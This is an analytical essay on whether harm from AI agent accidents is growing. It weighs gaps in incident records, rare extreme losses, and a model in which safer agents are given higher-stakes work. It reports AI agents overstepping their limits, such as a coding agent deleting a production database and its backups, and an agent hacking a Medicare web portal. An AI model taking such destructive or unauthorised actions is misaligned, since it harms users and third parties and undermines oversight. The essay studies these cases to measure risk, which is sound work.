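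The share of projects with coding-agent activity doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026. If recorded deletions by coding agents also doubled over that period, the chance of a deletion in a project using agents might not have changed. A fall in recorded deletions could mean that agents had improved, or that journalists no longer found deletions newsworthy.

The records can also get the severity wrong. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which contains an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. It is dated 27 April, the day Railway's recovery of the data became public. In the Replit case, too, the loss lasted about a day. An average based on first reports would count both losses as permanent.

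Other accidents come to light late or never. OpenAI notified Australia's government of the Medicare case on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, and the government's own systems had not detected it. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the case through a review it began after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. A company without the logs or the motive for such a review would not have found it.

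Even complete records would give a poor estimate of average severity if most of the harm came from a few extreme cases. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 accidents cost $100 and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $1,100, but a random sample of 100 accidents has a 90 percent chance of including only $100 accidents, which would make the estimate eleven times too low. An estimate from a database of several hundred accidents could be wrong by the same factor.

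### Fewer mistakes against more delegation

There are reasons besides falling error rates to expect accidents to shrink. Many accidents come from carelessness or ignorance, and a more capable agent can read the manual, check what a volume contains and notice a mistake before it spreads. Repairs also accumulate. Railway's 48-hour delay now protects every customer from every agent, so the next attempt to delete the wrong volume will be a nuisance instead of a crisis. People also seem to delegate cautiously. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them, and most actions on its platform are low-risk. Finally, more activity brings more benefit as well as more risk, which is why aviation regulators sensibly set their limits per flight hour. By that standard, the refund agent that costs 4 cents per action instead of 10 has improved.

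The opposing argument doesn't depend on anyone being reckless. A sensible employer delegates an action if its value v is greater than the expected loss, the chance of an accident p times its cost s. The costliest accident worth risking is therefore

s = v / p

If each action saves the shop $2 of staff time and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, the shop should delegate actions on which an accident would cost up to $2,000. If the chance falls to 1 in 5,000, the limit rises to $10,000, and the expected loss on the highest-stakes action is still $2. Expected losses on the old work fall by four-fifths, but the newly delegated work adds losses. If the shop has many tasks on which an accident would cost between $2,000 and $10,000, total losses rise.

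Employers may go further than this rule allows, for two reasons. First, they don't bear all the losses. PocketOS's customers, the rental firms, had no say in how its coding agent was set up, and neither did their own customers. Second, employers can't measure a small chance of an accident from their own experience. It takes about 15,000 actions without an accident to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance per action is below 1 in 5,000. The Claude Code users who had stopped approving each step in over 40 percent of their sessions had about 750 sessions of experience. Even 750 sessions without an accident would show, with the same confidence, only that fewer than one session in 250 includes one.

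The argument's weak point is its assumption that better models lead to more delegation. In Anthropic's data, people hand over more control as they gain experience, and the longest turns grew steadily between model releases. Inside Anthropic, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits the argument, but staff were also learning to use the tool during those months. If experience alone drives delegation, exposure will keep growing even if models stop improving, which would be worse for safety.

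There is better evidence that accidents are falling when agents' tasks stay the same than when they change. The reverse is true of the evidence that exposure is growing. Neither shows what has happened to total harm, which would fall only if accident rates dropped faster than use grew, and nothing published so far shows that. The claim that harm must rise is no better supported, because changes like Railway's can cut severity within a week, much faster than any model improves. Such changes help less with emails and payments, which nobody can reliably take back, so a person needs to approve these beforehand.

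Developers could answer much of this question with records they already have. Anthropic can count irreversible actions across its customers' agents, and OpenAI found the Medicare case in its own logs. If they published accidents per million irreversible actions, broken down by severity and by whether the agent had made a mistake or exceeded its authority, anyone could multiply the rate by the amount of use and see whether total harm was rising or falling.
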